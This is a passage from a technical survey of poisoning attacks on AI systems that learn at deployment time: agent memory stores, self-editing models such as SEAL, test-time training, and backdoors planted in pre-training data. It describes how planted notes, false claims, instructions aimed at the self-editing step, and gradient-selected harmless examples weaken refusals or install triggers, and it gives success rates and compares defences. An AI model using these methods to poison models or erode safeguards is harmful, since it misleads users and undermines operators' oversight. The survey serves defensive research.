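Defences can intervene when the agent writes a note, when it retrieves one, or just before it acts. Filters at the writing stage catch obviously harmful notes, but according to *MemPoison* (2026) they miss notes that do harm only in combination with others or when a trigger appears. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning, and that agents which write and retrieve more aggressively are easier to exploit. An operator could lower the risk by saving less, but the memory would be less useful.

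General safeguards partly protected the web agents. In one framework, Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, lowered MemVenom's overall success rate from 80% to 51%, and fixed safety rules lowered it to 76%. In another framework, each safeguard lowered it from 94% to about 76–78%.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, propose fading suspect notes instead of deleting them. Their method, DREAM, gives each note a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies its similarity score. Between tasks, it adds random noise to each note's embedding and scores how well the embedding holds up. A note that scores well below average becomes suspect, and its weight shrinks:

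new weight = old weight × e^(−λ), where λ = λ₀ × (1 + k × suspicion) × (1 − usefulness)

With their settings for a hospital-records agent (λ₀ = 0.4, k = 10), a fully suspect note with no record of usefulness falls from a weight of 1 to 0.01 in one round. An equally suspect note with a usefulness of 0.5 falls to 0.11. Unlike deletion, fading lets a wrongly suspected note recover.

The table compares DREAM with four other defences against AgentPoison, an attack that plants notes with a trigger. The results are for GPT-5.4-mini on hospital records and general-knowledge questions.

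| Defence | Attack success, hospital | Accuracy, hospital | Attack success, questions | Accuracy, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 71% | 60% | 26% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 66% | 40% | 29% |
| Second model that cleans retrieved notes | 100% | 80% | 22% | 31% |
| Small trained classifier | 100% | 73% | 20% | 41% |
| A-MemGuard | 65% | 74% | 7% | 47% |
| DREAM | 2% | 85% | 0% | 61% |

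A-MemGuard works through the task once with each retrieved note and drops notes that lead to unusual reasoning, which takes a lot of computation. It needed 380 seconds and about 75,000 tokens for ten queries, compared with 178 seconds and 46,000 tokens for DREAM, another defence. These figures only compare defences, so they don't show how much either one slows an undefended agent.

DREAM did less well with a different retrieval model. Its accuracy on the general-knowledge questions was 37%, compared with 47% for A-MemGuard and 51% for the small classifier. All three cut attack success to about 3% or less. DREAM also needed different settings for each of the two agents.

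It isn't clear why the noise test finds hostile notes. Part of the score compares an embedding with its noisy copy. The noise has no preferred direction, so that comparison depends on the embedding's length and on chance, not on the note's content. Used alone, it still cut attack success on hospital records to 4%. This may be because AgentPoison's notes had embeddings of unusual length, which an attacker might be able to change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the test could try to design notes that pass it, but consider this unlikely in practice. They didn't run such an attack, so DREAM has not yet been tested against the adaptive attacks that Tramèr and colleagues recommend.

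### A stored note and a changed weight

| | Stored note | Changed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone read it? | Yes, as ordinary text | No, only tests of behaviour reveal its effect |
| Can someone trace it to its source? | Yes, if the system records where each note came from | Only if the operator logs the training text, and then only by rerunning the updates |
| Can someone delete it? | Yes, along with any copies | The whole adapter, but not one text's share of it |
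| Does it stay with one user? | Yes, if each user has a separate store | Yes, if each user has a separate adapter |
| Does it act only on relevant input? | Mostly, since the system must retrieve it first | It takes part in every answer, though its effect may be narrow |

The clearest advantage of notes over adapters is that people can read them and trace their origins. Rehberger's false memories were plain sentences, and users of such assistants can open a settings page and remove them. Yang and colleagues' tool could trace a note that Letta supplied before the twentieth session back to the write that created it in the first. An adapter can't be read or traced this way, because none of its numbers corresponds to a particular message. Reading a note doesn't always reveal the danger, though, because a note that looks harmless may do damage only in combination with another.

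Hostile notes are hard to delete because agents copy them. When an agent retrieves a hostile note and acts on it, the record of that session may become a new note. With A-MEM and the refined texts, 63% of the tasks that retrieved any poison retrieved at least one such copy, so deleting the original notes would have left those tasks exposed.

Removing a hostile text is harder once it has changed the model's weights. Suppose a model has one weight that starts at 0, a learning rate of 0.5, and a loss of half the squared distance from a target. A hostile text with target 10 moves the weight to 5, and an honest text with target 2 then moves it to 3.5. Subtracting the hostile step of 5 leaves −1.5, but training on the honest text alone would have given 1. The results differ because the honest step was computed from a weight the hostile text had already moved. To remove one text exactly, the operator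 has to restore a copy saved before that text and repeat all the later updates.

Separate memory stores protect other users as well as separate adapters do. In the last row, the difference between the two is smaller than the table suggests. Memory systems often retrieved hostile notes for unrelated tasks, but the agent's own judgement limited the damage. Feng and colleagues' session adapters also had little effect outside the attacker's topic.

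Several lessons from notes apply to weights. Researchers should measure separately whether hostile text enters the loss, whether the update makes the harmful answer more likely, and whether a later request brings that answer out. They should also test in later sessions. As with notes, screening training texts one at a time can miss an attack, because the small effects of many texts can add up in the weights.

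Defences that work on retrieval don't carry over to a system that fine-tunes on its notes, because a model with changed weights has no retrieval step to filter. The protection from 50 sessions of harmless history may not carry over either. That history pushed the hostile note down the retrieval ranking, but later training may not reverse an earlier update.

Notes are better suited than weight updates to attacks that depend on an exact detail, such as a bank account or an e-mail address. A-MEM and Letta can keep such a detail word for word, while the pass-key test of TTT-E2E suggests that weight updates usually lose it. An attacker who wanted invoices sent to a particular address would probably do better with a note. Weight updates might work better for weakening a model's refusals.

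## Documents that steer the training data a model writes for itself

Memory systems usually store a model's summary of a text, and the summary may keep or drop a hostile claim. Self-editing models have a similar intermediate step, because they update their weights by training on text they have written about a document.

A model can train on a stranger's document directly, as in TTT-E2E, or on text it writes about the document. The document's author controls the exact wording of the training data only in the first case. But the model may learn a planted claim better in the second case, because it can restate the claim several times, and models learn facts much better from varied statements than from a single passage.

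### How SEAL learns from a passage

SEAL trains a model to write useful self-edits. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tested it mainly on SQuAD, a collection of short passages with questions and reference answers. For each passage, SEAL runs an inner loop:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a self-edit, by default a list of statements that follow from it.
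2. The system trains a LoRA adapter on the list. Each line is a separate training text, and the system goes through the list ten times.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Another model marks the answers, and the share it marks correct becomes the reward.

The outer loop uses these rewards to improve the model's self-edits. In each round, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The system tests every self-edit three times, keeps the best one for each passage and fine-tunes the model on those 50 self-edits. A round runs 750 inner loops, which takes about six hours on two high-end GPUs. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds.

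The reward doesn't depend on whether the passage is true, because the marking model compares each answer with the reference answer and is told not to use outside knowledge. If a passage contained a false claim and the reference answers repeated it, the outer loop would favour self-edits that taught the claim well. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a future system could learn from unlabelled documents by having the model write its own test questions, in which case a hostile document would shape both the training data and the test.

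The table shows how many questions Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly without the passage, after training on one passage or on 200 together.

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and self-written statements, no outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

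Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing. The format of the self-edit also mattered. When the prompt asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways, accuracy on single passages was 49.4% before the outer loop and 55.6% after two rounds. These passages were truthful, but nothing in the method would make it less effective on false statements that the model has no basis for rejecting.

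In a second task, the self-edit contained training settings instead of facts. Given a few solved ARC puzzles, Llama 3.2 1B chose how to vary the examples, the learning rate, the number of epochs and whether the loss should cover all tokens or only the outputs. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. The test had only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings.

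### Forgetting, and the 2026 successors

Zweiger and colleagues also updated a model on eight passages in turn and found that accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. The decline was much larger in *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which applied SEAL's procedure to 100 passages in a row. At the end, the model correctly answered 1.3% of the questions about earlier passages, compared with 28.2% before any updates. Even right after each update, accuracy on the new passage averaged only 13.7%.

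A method called SCoL has the model choose which of its layers to update. It rewards the model for accuracy on the current passage and penalizes any loss of accuracy on earlier ones. Accuracy right after each update rose to 35.4%, but by the end, accuracy on earlier passages was 20.5%, still lower than if the model had never trained on them. An attacker might therefore harm such a system just by sending it many documents, even if they contain nothing false.

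SCoL can also run without reference answers. The reward is then the rise in the text's log-probability after the update, minus a penalty for making earlier texts less likely. A false document can get a high reward as easily as a true one.

In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote the instructions for its own self-edits, including some training settings. It wrote them before it saw the passages, so a passage could change the training text but not the settings. The best accuracy with instructions the model wrote was 45.1%, below the 50.3% from SEAL's rewriting prompt.

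Cheong and colleagues also note that SEAL's released code adds the original passage to the self-written text before training, so the model can still train on a claim that it left out of its self-edit. They removed the passage from their own runs to measure the effect of the self-written text alone. An operator could do the same for security, so that the model trains only on text it has written.

*Cortex* (2026) trains a student copy of the model to match the predictions of a teacher copy. Only the teacher has the document in its context. If a hostile document changed the teacher's answers, the student would learn to give the changed answers even without the document in its context.

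### One false claim on its way into the weights

Zweiger and colleagues did not test hostile passages, and no one appears to have published such a test on SEAL or its successors. An invented example and evidence from related systems show what could happen at each step.

Suppose a company publishes a page about water filters with ten sentences of equal length. Nine are true. The other says that regulators recalled a rival's filter, the Velmar, because 40,000 of them had leaked lead. A model reads the page and writes a self-edit of eight lines, three of which come from the false sentence:

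- Regulators recalled the Velmar filter.
- Some Velmar filters leaked lead.
- Velmar products may be unsafe for families.

The false sentence makes up 10% of the page but accounts for three of the eight lines in the self-edit (37.5%). With SEAL's settings for single passages, the system would take 30 training steps on those three lines, whereas TTT-E2E would train on the sentence once. The self-edit also drops the number and turns a claim about one product into a claim about the whole brand.

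The model might also leave the claim out because it seems unimportant or contradicts something the model already knows. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) measured how well a model's prior knowledge can identify lies. They trained small models on a stream of short claims, some of them lies, and compared the probability the original model gave each claim with the probability it gave its own answer. The gap between the two separated lies about known facts from true new facts fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true claim, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the AUC was only 0.53 when the true claims were updates to known facts. A model that left out every claim that contradicted what it knew would also leave out true updates, and it would have no basis for rejecting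 a claim about an unfamiliar brand like Velmar.

The study is the closest to a test with hostile documents, although the system trained directly on the claims. When the system selected the claims most surprising to the model, the model absorbed 99–100% of the lies about known facts and 68–86% of the lies about invented people. In a separate comparison, the model absorbed 99.5% of the lies about known facts when trained on surprising claims and 88.9% when trained on the same number of random claims. Adding a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time cut the figure to 17%. Checking for damage to unrelated knowledge did not filter out lies, because a lie mainly changes the fact it concerns. SCoL's penalty for forgetting would probably miss the Velmar claim for the same reason.

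After training directly on surprising claims, the model repeated 98% of the lies about known facts when the prompt used the original words, but no system repeated more than 37% when the questions were reworded. Training on self-written data could remove this limitation, because the model would learn from several wordings of the same claim.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, provide the best evidence for this. They trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, most of which contradicted common knowledge, such as a metal that melts when it is cooled. Some models saw the same statement repeated in two formats, and others saw 24 varied examples. After training on the repeated statement, models could often recite a fact but not use it. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher when the grader accepted any answer that contained the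 fact than when the answer had to be correct. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Training eight times as long on the repeated statement did not consistently improve accuracy on questions that required using the fact.

After learning twenty facts in sequence, models that trained on repeated statements answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% for those that trained on varied examples. The difference came from how the models trained on later facts, not from how they had learned the earlier one. Accuracy on the original fact was 44% to 48% after training on ten later facts with varied examples, but 8% to 9% after training on ten with repeated statements. Restating the Velmar claim in several ways would therefore make it more usable at first, but how long the system retained it would depend on what it trained on next.

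Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the varied examples, and it is a much stronger model than the ones O'Neill and colleagues were updating. A small model might write less useful examples for itself. The repeated statements also changed the weights more than the varied examples did, which may explain some of the forgetting.

### What remains of the claim

A model trained on a false story can repeat its gist without its details. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a Qwen3.5 model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 over fires they were suspected of lighting deliberately. After training on the false posts, the model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected posts and 1 of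 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that didn't mention arson. The count after the false posts varied widely between the three training runs (5, 2 and 8 out of 12), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The model sometimes repeated the arson story without the false number. In the Velmar example, the model might likewise tell a user that the brand's filters leak lead without claiming that 40,000 were affected. The falsehood would then be harder to check, because the user would have no figure to look up.

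Direct questions can overstate or understate how much a planted claim affects a model's other answers. Tian and Rizoiu also trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities. In direct comparisons of the true and false capitals, the models preferred the false one in 96% to 100% of cases. In a game that used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a capital, false picks rose by only 2 to 14 points over models trained on true statements. At a lower dose, some facts passed the direct test but still led to wrong picks. SEAL's evaluation asks only direct questions about each passage, so it would not show how a planted claim affected advice or decisions.

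Studies of synthetic-document fine-tuning, in which researchers train a model on many documents that treat a false claim as true, give further indirect evidence. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models adopted a false claim most strongly when the documents agreed with each other and stated it directly, while realistic documents and credible sources mattered less. Statements that a model writes from a single passage would often be both consistent and direct. The model might also drop phrases such as "according to the manufacturer", which would make the claim harder to trace but might not make the model much more likely to believe it.

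These studies used far more text than a self-edit, which may have only a dozen lines. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained its comparison models on 10,000 documents per fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also warns that researchers can't assume a model believes a fact after this training. The model may be playing a role or repeating the fact only in certain contexts.

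### Instructions to the editor, and changes in behaviour

A document could also include an instruction for the model that writes the self-edit, such as to repeat one statement, omit another or write about a different subject. This is a prompt injection whose output becomes training data. It works only if the model follows the instruction, whereas a planted false fact requires only that the model summarise the page faithfully. On the direct route, the system would train on the instruction as ordinary text, and the model would have no chance to carry it out first.

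A document might also influence how strongly the system trains. In the ARC task, the model reads the examples and then chooses the learning rate and number of epochs, so hostile examples could push it towards a harmful setting. When training the model, Zweiger and colleagues discarded settings that needed more than 375 steps, mainly to save time. A similar cap during deployment would limit the number of steps but not the learning rate. An operator could remove this influence by fixing all the settings before the model sees the document, as Cheong and colleagues did.

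An attacker might instead want to change how the model behaves, such as by making it refuse less often or favour one company in its advice. One of SEAL's alternative prompts tells the model to rewrite a passage as questions and answers, which resembles the data in the few-shot attacks on single requests. To reproduce those attacks through a self-edit, the attacker would have to get the model itself to write compliant answers, which its safety training might prevent. Safety training would be less of an obstacle to text that favours a company, because such text would look harmless. Zweiger and colleagues measured accuracy, not refusals or bias, so it isn't known whether self-edits change these behaviours even without an attacker.

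Weight updates can also change a model's behaviour without any attacker. After O'Neill and colleagues wrote twenty facts into a model using varied examples, its average score on a small test of mathematics, general knowledge and following format instructions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. An experiment on hostile self-edits would therefore need a control that uses honest documents.

### Whether rewriting removes poison

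A self-edit is readable text, so an operator can check it against the document before the system trains on it, reject lines that the document doesn't support and keep a copy. This would catch many instructions to the editor, because they would make the self-edit depart from the document's subject. It would not catch the Velmar claim, because the document supports it. The operator would need an independent source to check that claim, but Metales and Grabenheinrich found that their system did worse with sources than with the judge alone when the attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the lies.

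*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting as a defence, but *Phantom Transfer* (2026) argues that poisoning can survive defences that act on the training data. Rewriting seems most likely to help when an attack depends on exact wording, and least likely when it depends on the text's meaning, which a good rewrite is supposed to preserve.

*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that when models trained on poisoned text generated synthetic data, less than 0.1% of the output contained the poison, even when poison had made up 40% of the original training data. This result may offer less reassurance about SEAL, because those models were not reading the poisoned text while they wrote. In SEAL, the hostile passage is in the context and the prompt asks the model to write about it, so the planted claim is much more likely to appear in the output. The low figure also applies only to the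 existing attacks the study examined, not to its own attack, which is designed to make poison spread through synthetic data.

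## Text chosen to move the weights in a particular direction

Most of the attackers described so far chose text for its meaning, such as messages that escalate towards a harmful request or a false claim about a rival's product. An attacker with a copy of the model could instead compute which text would change the weights in a chosen way. That text might look harmless and so get past a filter for harmful content.

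### One optimisation inside another

The attacker wants the text x that minimises

L(W′(x)), where W′(x) is the result of training the weights W on x

L is the attacker's loss, for example the loss of a particular answer to a particular question. The operator's update rule determines W′(x), and the attacker controls only x. To calculate exactly how to improve a candidate text, the attacker has to trace how each change to it would alter every training step and then L. This takes too much computation when a large network trains for thousands of steps.

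Gradient matching is an approximation that takes less computation. The attacker looks for text whose gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of L, so that ordinary training on the text also lowers L. The usual measure of alignment is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. In the two-weight example from the first section, the harmful answer's loss gradient is (−2, −1) and text A's is (−3, 1), which gives a similarity of 0.71. A text whose gradient was perfectly aligned and as long as text A's would raise the answer's probability from 2% to 4.1%, compared with 3.3% for text A.

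Researchers first made this work on images. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) tried to make a classifier mislabel one chosen photograph without altering that photograph. They slightly changed a small share of the training images, kept the correct labels, and trained new networks on the whole collection. Their method, gradient matching, took less than four GPU hours to poison ImageNet, while an earlier method that simulated training steps would have needed more than 500 GPU days. When they changed 0.05% of the images by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, the attack succeeded on a ResNet-18 80% of the time.

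The attack worked less well when training differed from what the attacker had planned for. On CIFAR-10, it always succeeded when the new network trained on the images as they were, but only 32.5% of the time when training randomly shifted and flipped them. Including shifts and flips in the attacker's search raised the success rate to 91%. In another test, images prepared on a ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials against that design and 8% against VGG11, a quite different design. Preparing the images on several designs at once raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

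Text is harder to optimise than images because an attacker must swap whole tokens from a fixed list and can't make small adjustments like brightening a pixel. With a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, a 256-token passage has roughly 10^1,200 possible versions. One workaround is to search over blends of tokens, which can vary smoothly, and convert the blends to real tokens at the end, but the resulting text often reads as nonsense. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that *Infusion*, a 2026 attack that edits existing training examples, changed behaviour reliably only in vision models. Its effects on language models weakened with longer training.

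The attacker's goal is also harder to specify for text than for image classification. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten possible outputs, while there are about 10^470 possible 100-token answers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) argues that targeted attacks on text therefore need separate guarantees, because preventing arbitrary changes to a model's output does little to show whether an attacker can produce a specific harmful one.

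### Harmless examples with harmful gradients

An attacker can avoid searching over tokens by choosing from text that already exists. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for ordinary training examples that would weaken a model's refusals. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of instructions and answers, and removed entries with openly harmful content or refusals. They scored each remaining example by its gradient's similarity to the average gradient of ten harmful answers, minus its similarity to the average gradient of safe answers to the same ten requests.

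Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on the 100 highest-scoring examples took only 25 training steps, with five passes in batches of 20. A second scoring method compared the model's internal activations instead of its gradients. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 520 harmful requests, averaged over five runs. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with none of these requests.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
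|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 examples chosen by activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| The whole collection | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, about the same as fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca examples chosen by gradient. These harmless examples were often lists, bullet points or math problems, which an operator could hardly ban. Examples selected with the 7B model also made the 13B version more harmful.

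Similarity to harmful answers alone was a poor predictor of attack success. Without a comparison with safe answers, the 100 most similar Dolly examples gave an attack success rate of 4.9%, and the 100 least similar gave 47.9%. With the comparison, the rates were 53.3% and 17.5%. He et al. suspect that the simpler score missed other factors. One may be that the same training text can make both a compliant answer and a refusal more likely. If an update adds 0.5 to the log-probability of a particular compliant answer and 0.8 to that of a particular refusal, the refusal becomes more likely relative to the compliant answer. An attacker therefore needs text that favours compliance over refusal, which similarity to harmful answers alone does not measure.

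This also helps explain why harmless text on the same topic did not weaken refusals on average in Feng and colleagues' control. Text with a harmful gradient may be uncommon among harmless texts, so an attacker would have to search for it. The examples from He and colleagues also included answers, and the loss covered only those answers. An attacker could supply such answers to a service that accepts training examples, but not to one that trains only on users' questions.

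### A response that the training data never contained

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) applies gradient matching directly to text so that the owner of a dataset can find out whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner invents a secret prompt of random tokens and a short random response, then prepares other sequences whose gradients resemble that of the secret pair. The owner adds these sequences to the dataset but leaves out the pair itself.

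The experiments used models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poisoned. Each test gave a model the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the secret response was among the model's most likely next tokens. A random token appears among the top 20 about 0.04% of the time. With four secret responses of five tokens each, the 1.4B model's result had about a 10⁻⁵⁵ probability of occurring by chance. In a separate check, a poisoned model wrote the secret response after the secret prompt but not after other prompts. The poisoned models scored no worse on benchmarks than clean models.

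The data never contained the whole secret pair, but the one prepared sequence that the paper prints repeats several individual tokens from the secret. Repeating tokens does not fully explain the result, however. On the 360M model, sequences that just placed tokens from the prompt and response together gave a chance probability of 10⁻⁴ at best, compared with 10⁻¹⁴ for gradient matching. Putting the secret pair itself in the data worked better than either method.

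The attacker needs to know the tokenizer and the general architecture, but not the model's exact size. Sequences prepared on the 1.4B model worked better against the 135M model than sequences prepared on a 135M model. A standard quality classifier rejected every sequence, so the poison is easy to filter. The attack also takes a lot of text. In one of the main comparisons, the poison made up 0.003% of 5 billion tokens, or 150,000 tokens, which is more than fits in a 128K context.

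### Precise changes from ordinary-looking text

Prepared text doesn't have to be nonsense if the attacker can run a much larger search. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained one model to rephrase Wikipedia articles so that GPT-2, a small older language model, would acquire a chosen property by training on the results. They differentiated through GPT-2's training run to calculate how much each rephrasing contributed to that property, and used that number as the reward. In one experiment, after GPT-2 trained for 96 steps on 1,024 rephrasings each, the signs of the changes in a 21 × 21 patch of its weights formed a QR code that a phone could scan.

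The search took 200 rounds and about 20 million rephrasings. In smaller experiments with a 42-pixel picture, only a search that modelled all 96 steps with Adam, the optimizer family that includes AdamW, produced a perfect picture. Searches that assumed plain gradient descent failed. For a single step of plain gradient descent, the calculation reduces to the inner product from the first section. That first-order rule was accurate enough for He and colleagues to find examples that weaken refusals, but it is too crude to set 42 signs.

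In another test, the goal was to make a Llama 3.2 model predict a particular 32-character identifier after one training step. The rephrasing model ended up writing the identifier into its text, although its prompt didn't mention it. This suggests that when an attacker can write anything, the obvious text is often close to the best one. A compute-heavy search is more useful when a filter blocks the obvious text.

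### How many poisoned documents a model needs

The largest study of poisoning in pre-training used documents that directly demonstrated the behaviour the attacker wanted. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then the trigger, then random tokens. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more clean data for larger models, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data and ran each set-up three times.

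At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack and 100 were not. The 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would become impractical for large models.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. Both backdoors are simple, and a more complicated behaviour might need more documents.

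The 250-document figure doesn't transfer directly to TTT. At one step per 1K tokens, TTT-E2E would take about 420 steps to process 420,000 tokens, while a full 128K context provides 128. But because the learning rates differ, one TTT step may change the model much more than one step of pre-training. As in pre-training, clean text may protect a model less than its share of the data suggests.

### What changes at test time

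Several features of TTT make it easier to steer the weights than in pre-training. Someone who poisons a pre-training set does not know the model's starting weights. A system with episodic resets begins from the same weights every time, and if the model is open, the attacker can rehearse on a private copy. An attacker who is also the user writes most or all of the training text, while Bouaziz and colleagues controlled less than 0.005% of theirs. Taking only a few small steps also keeps the weights near their starting point, where the first-order approximation is most accurate.

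Meta-learned starting weights probably help the attacker too. TTT-E2E's outer loop favours weights for which training on one passage improves predictions of the next. To first order, this makes the gradients of neighbouring passages point in similar directions, so a passage on the attacker's subject may have a useful gradient without any search. However, the outer loop trained on natural text, so it isn't clear how these weights would respond to engineered nonsense.

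An operator can make the weights harder to steer by keeping the learning rate, optimizer and choice of layers private. A LoRA adapter usually starts with the matrix A random and B at zero, so the first step changes only B, by an amount that depends on A. If the service draws a new A for each session, the attacker cannot compute the exact step. But two gradients that point in similar directions in the full weights still do so, on average, after being multiplied by the random matrix. An attack that only needs to weaken refusals might still work despite this error, but one that needs an exact change probably would not.

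Other people's text in the same step also dilutes the attacker's contribution. In their online test, Hu and colleagues updated the adapter once per 100 questions, so each question supplied about 1% of the gradient before weighting. Dilution alone is a weak defence if the attacker can keep sending text. In Bouaziz and colleagues' smaller runs, a 512-token sequence made up 0.1% of a training batch, and the models still learned the secret because such sequences recurred throughout training. Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned documents when each batch contained many of them, and they suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. On a service with a cumulative adapter, an attacker might therefore do better by sending one message in each of many batches than by sending many messages in one batch.

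### Whether anyone has aimed an update through TTT

No published experiment appears to have optimised text against a language model's test-time update and produced a chosen change. Feng and colleagues' escalating chat queries come closest, but another model wrote them by following a conversational pattern, without using gradients.

*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* calls it intractable to optimise a set of supplied examples jointly. Its few-shot attack succeeded on almost every request with randomly drawn pairs, so optimising them would help little unless the attacker also wants the examples to look harmless.

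Thrush and colleagues describe a method that runs the nested search at test time for a useful goal. The method, MASS (Kaya and Rui, 2026), trains a model on data it generates for each problem and differentiates through one training step to learn which data helped. An attacker with a copy of the model could run the same calculation with a harmful goal. A simpler attack would submit harmless examples, of the kind He and colleagues used, to a service that trains on supplied examples. He and colleagues trained for 25 steps, not many more than the ten that some of the single-request attacks used, but each step averaged over 20 examples, and a service might accept only a handful.

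## How long an injected update lasts

An attacker who steers an update also needs it to last until the model gives the answer they want. A user who wants help with a harmful request may need the update to last only a few seconds. Someone who plants a false claim about a rival's product needs it to last until a customer asks about that product, perhaps months later and in a different conversation.

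The operator decides how long a change lasts. The system can discard it after one request, keep it for one session, store it in one user's adapter, or write it into weights that everyone shares. Google's Vertex AI platform already lets customers tune Gemini models with LoRA adapters, each of which needs only as much memory as a short phone video, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. These customers start the training themselves, but a service that updated each user's adapter automatically could store the results the same way.

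| How long the change lasts | Method and setting | Whose text trains the model | Whose answers can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Few-step updates in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* | The user's | The answer to that request |
| One sequence | TTT-E2E | The user's and that of any document in the context | The rest of that sequence |
| One task | Agent adapters in *No Time Like the Present* | The agent's and, in one version, its environment's | The rest of that task |
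| One session | The chat adapter that Feng and colleagues attacked | The user's | The user's later answers in that session |
| One passage, or a series of passages in a separate test | SEAL | The model's, based on the passage | Any answer from the updated model |
| Until the customer deletes it | Gemini adapters tuned on Vertex AI | The customer's, including anything outsiders wrote | Everyone who uses that adapter |
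| The whole stream of questions | TTRL and TLM's online test | Everyone's questions, and in TTRL the model's answers | Everyone who asks later |
| The whole stream of images | TENT, CoTTA and other continually adapting classifiers | Everyone's images | Everyone who sends an image later |

In the attacks on single requests and chat sessions, attackers change the answers they themselves receive, so the harm falls on whoever they then target. TTT-E2E and the agent adapters also expose honest users to text written by strangers. One person's text can change the answers in someone else's conversation only if both conversations share an adapter or the model's weights.

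### What a reset guarantees

An episodic reset returns the weights to their exact starting values, so the previous request has no effect on the next one. Unlike a filter, the reset provides this guarantee even if the operator doesn't recognise an attack.

But the system has to reset everything that training changed, including the optimizer's state. An optimizer such as AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients, and at its usual setting 90% of that average carries over from one step to the next. If a service restored the weights but kept the average, the first update of the next session would come mostly from the attacker's gradients. After ten steps, those gradients would still make up about 35% of the average.

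A reset also comes too late to protect the request that caused the update. Antonelli and colleagues restored the weights after every answer, which they describe as standard practice, but their few-shot attack still succeeded on nearly every request.

A reset also cannot undo what the model did while its weights were changed. An agent may have sent an e-mail or saved a note that it will read in a later session. The service may also have logged the model's answers for later training, as CLaaS does with past interactions. If a service deletes every session's adapter but fine-tunes its shared model on each month's logs, a harmful answer from one poisoned session could become a training example for everyone's model, even if every reset worked.

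With a stored adapter, the operator also has to choose which weights to restore. Restoring the copy saved after the last session would keep any poison from earlier sessions, while restoring the base model would remove the poison along with everything the user had taught the model. An older copy would be a compromise, but the operator would lose or have to repeat the legitimate updates made since then.

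### Restoring a little at a time

Researchers have tested policies between these extremes mostly on image classifiers that adapt continually. They wanted to keep the classifiers from getting worse by training on their own wrong predictions, so none of the experiments in this part involved an attacker.

Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, introduced CoTTA, which trains every weight in the network. After each step it picks a small random share of the weights and returns them to their original values:

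new weight = original weight with probability p, otherwise the trained weight

They set p to 0.01. On CIFAR-10-C, adding this restoration to the rest of the method raised accuracy from 82.6% to 83.8%.

Suppose a hostile update changes all the weights, and afterwards only restoration affects them, resetting a random 1% at each step. About 99% of the weights still carry the change after one step, and about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100 steps. It takes 69 steps to remove half of the change and about 460 to remove 99% of it. The arithmetic is the same if the system instead shrinks every weight's change by 1% at each step.

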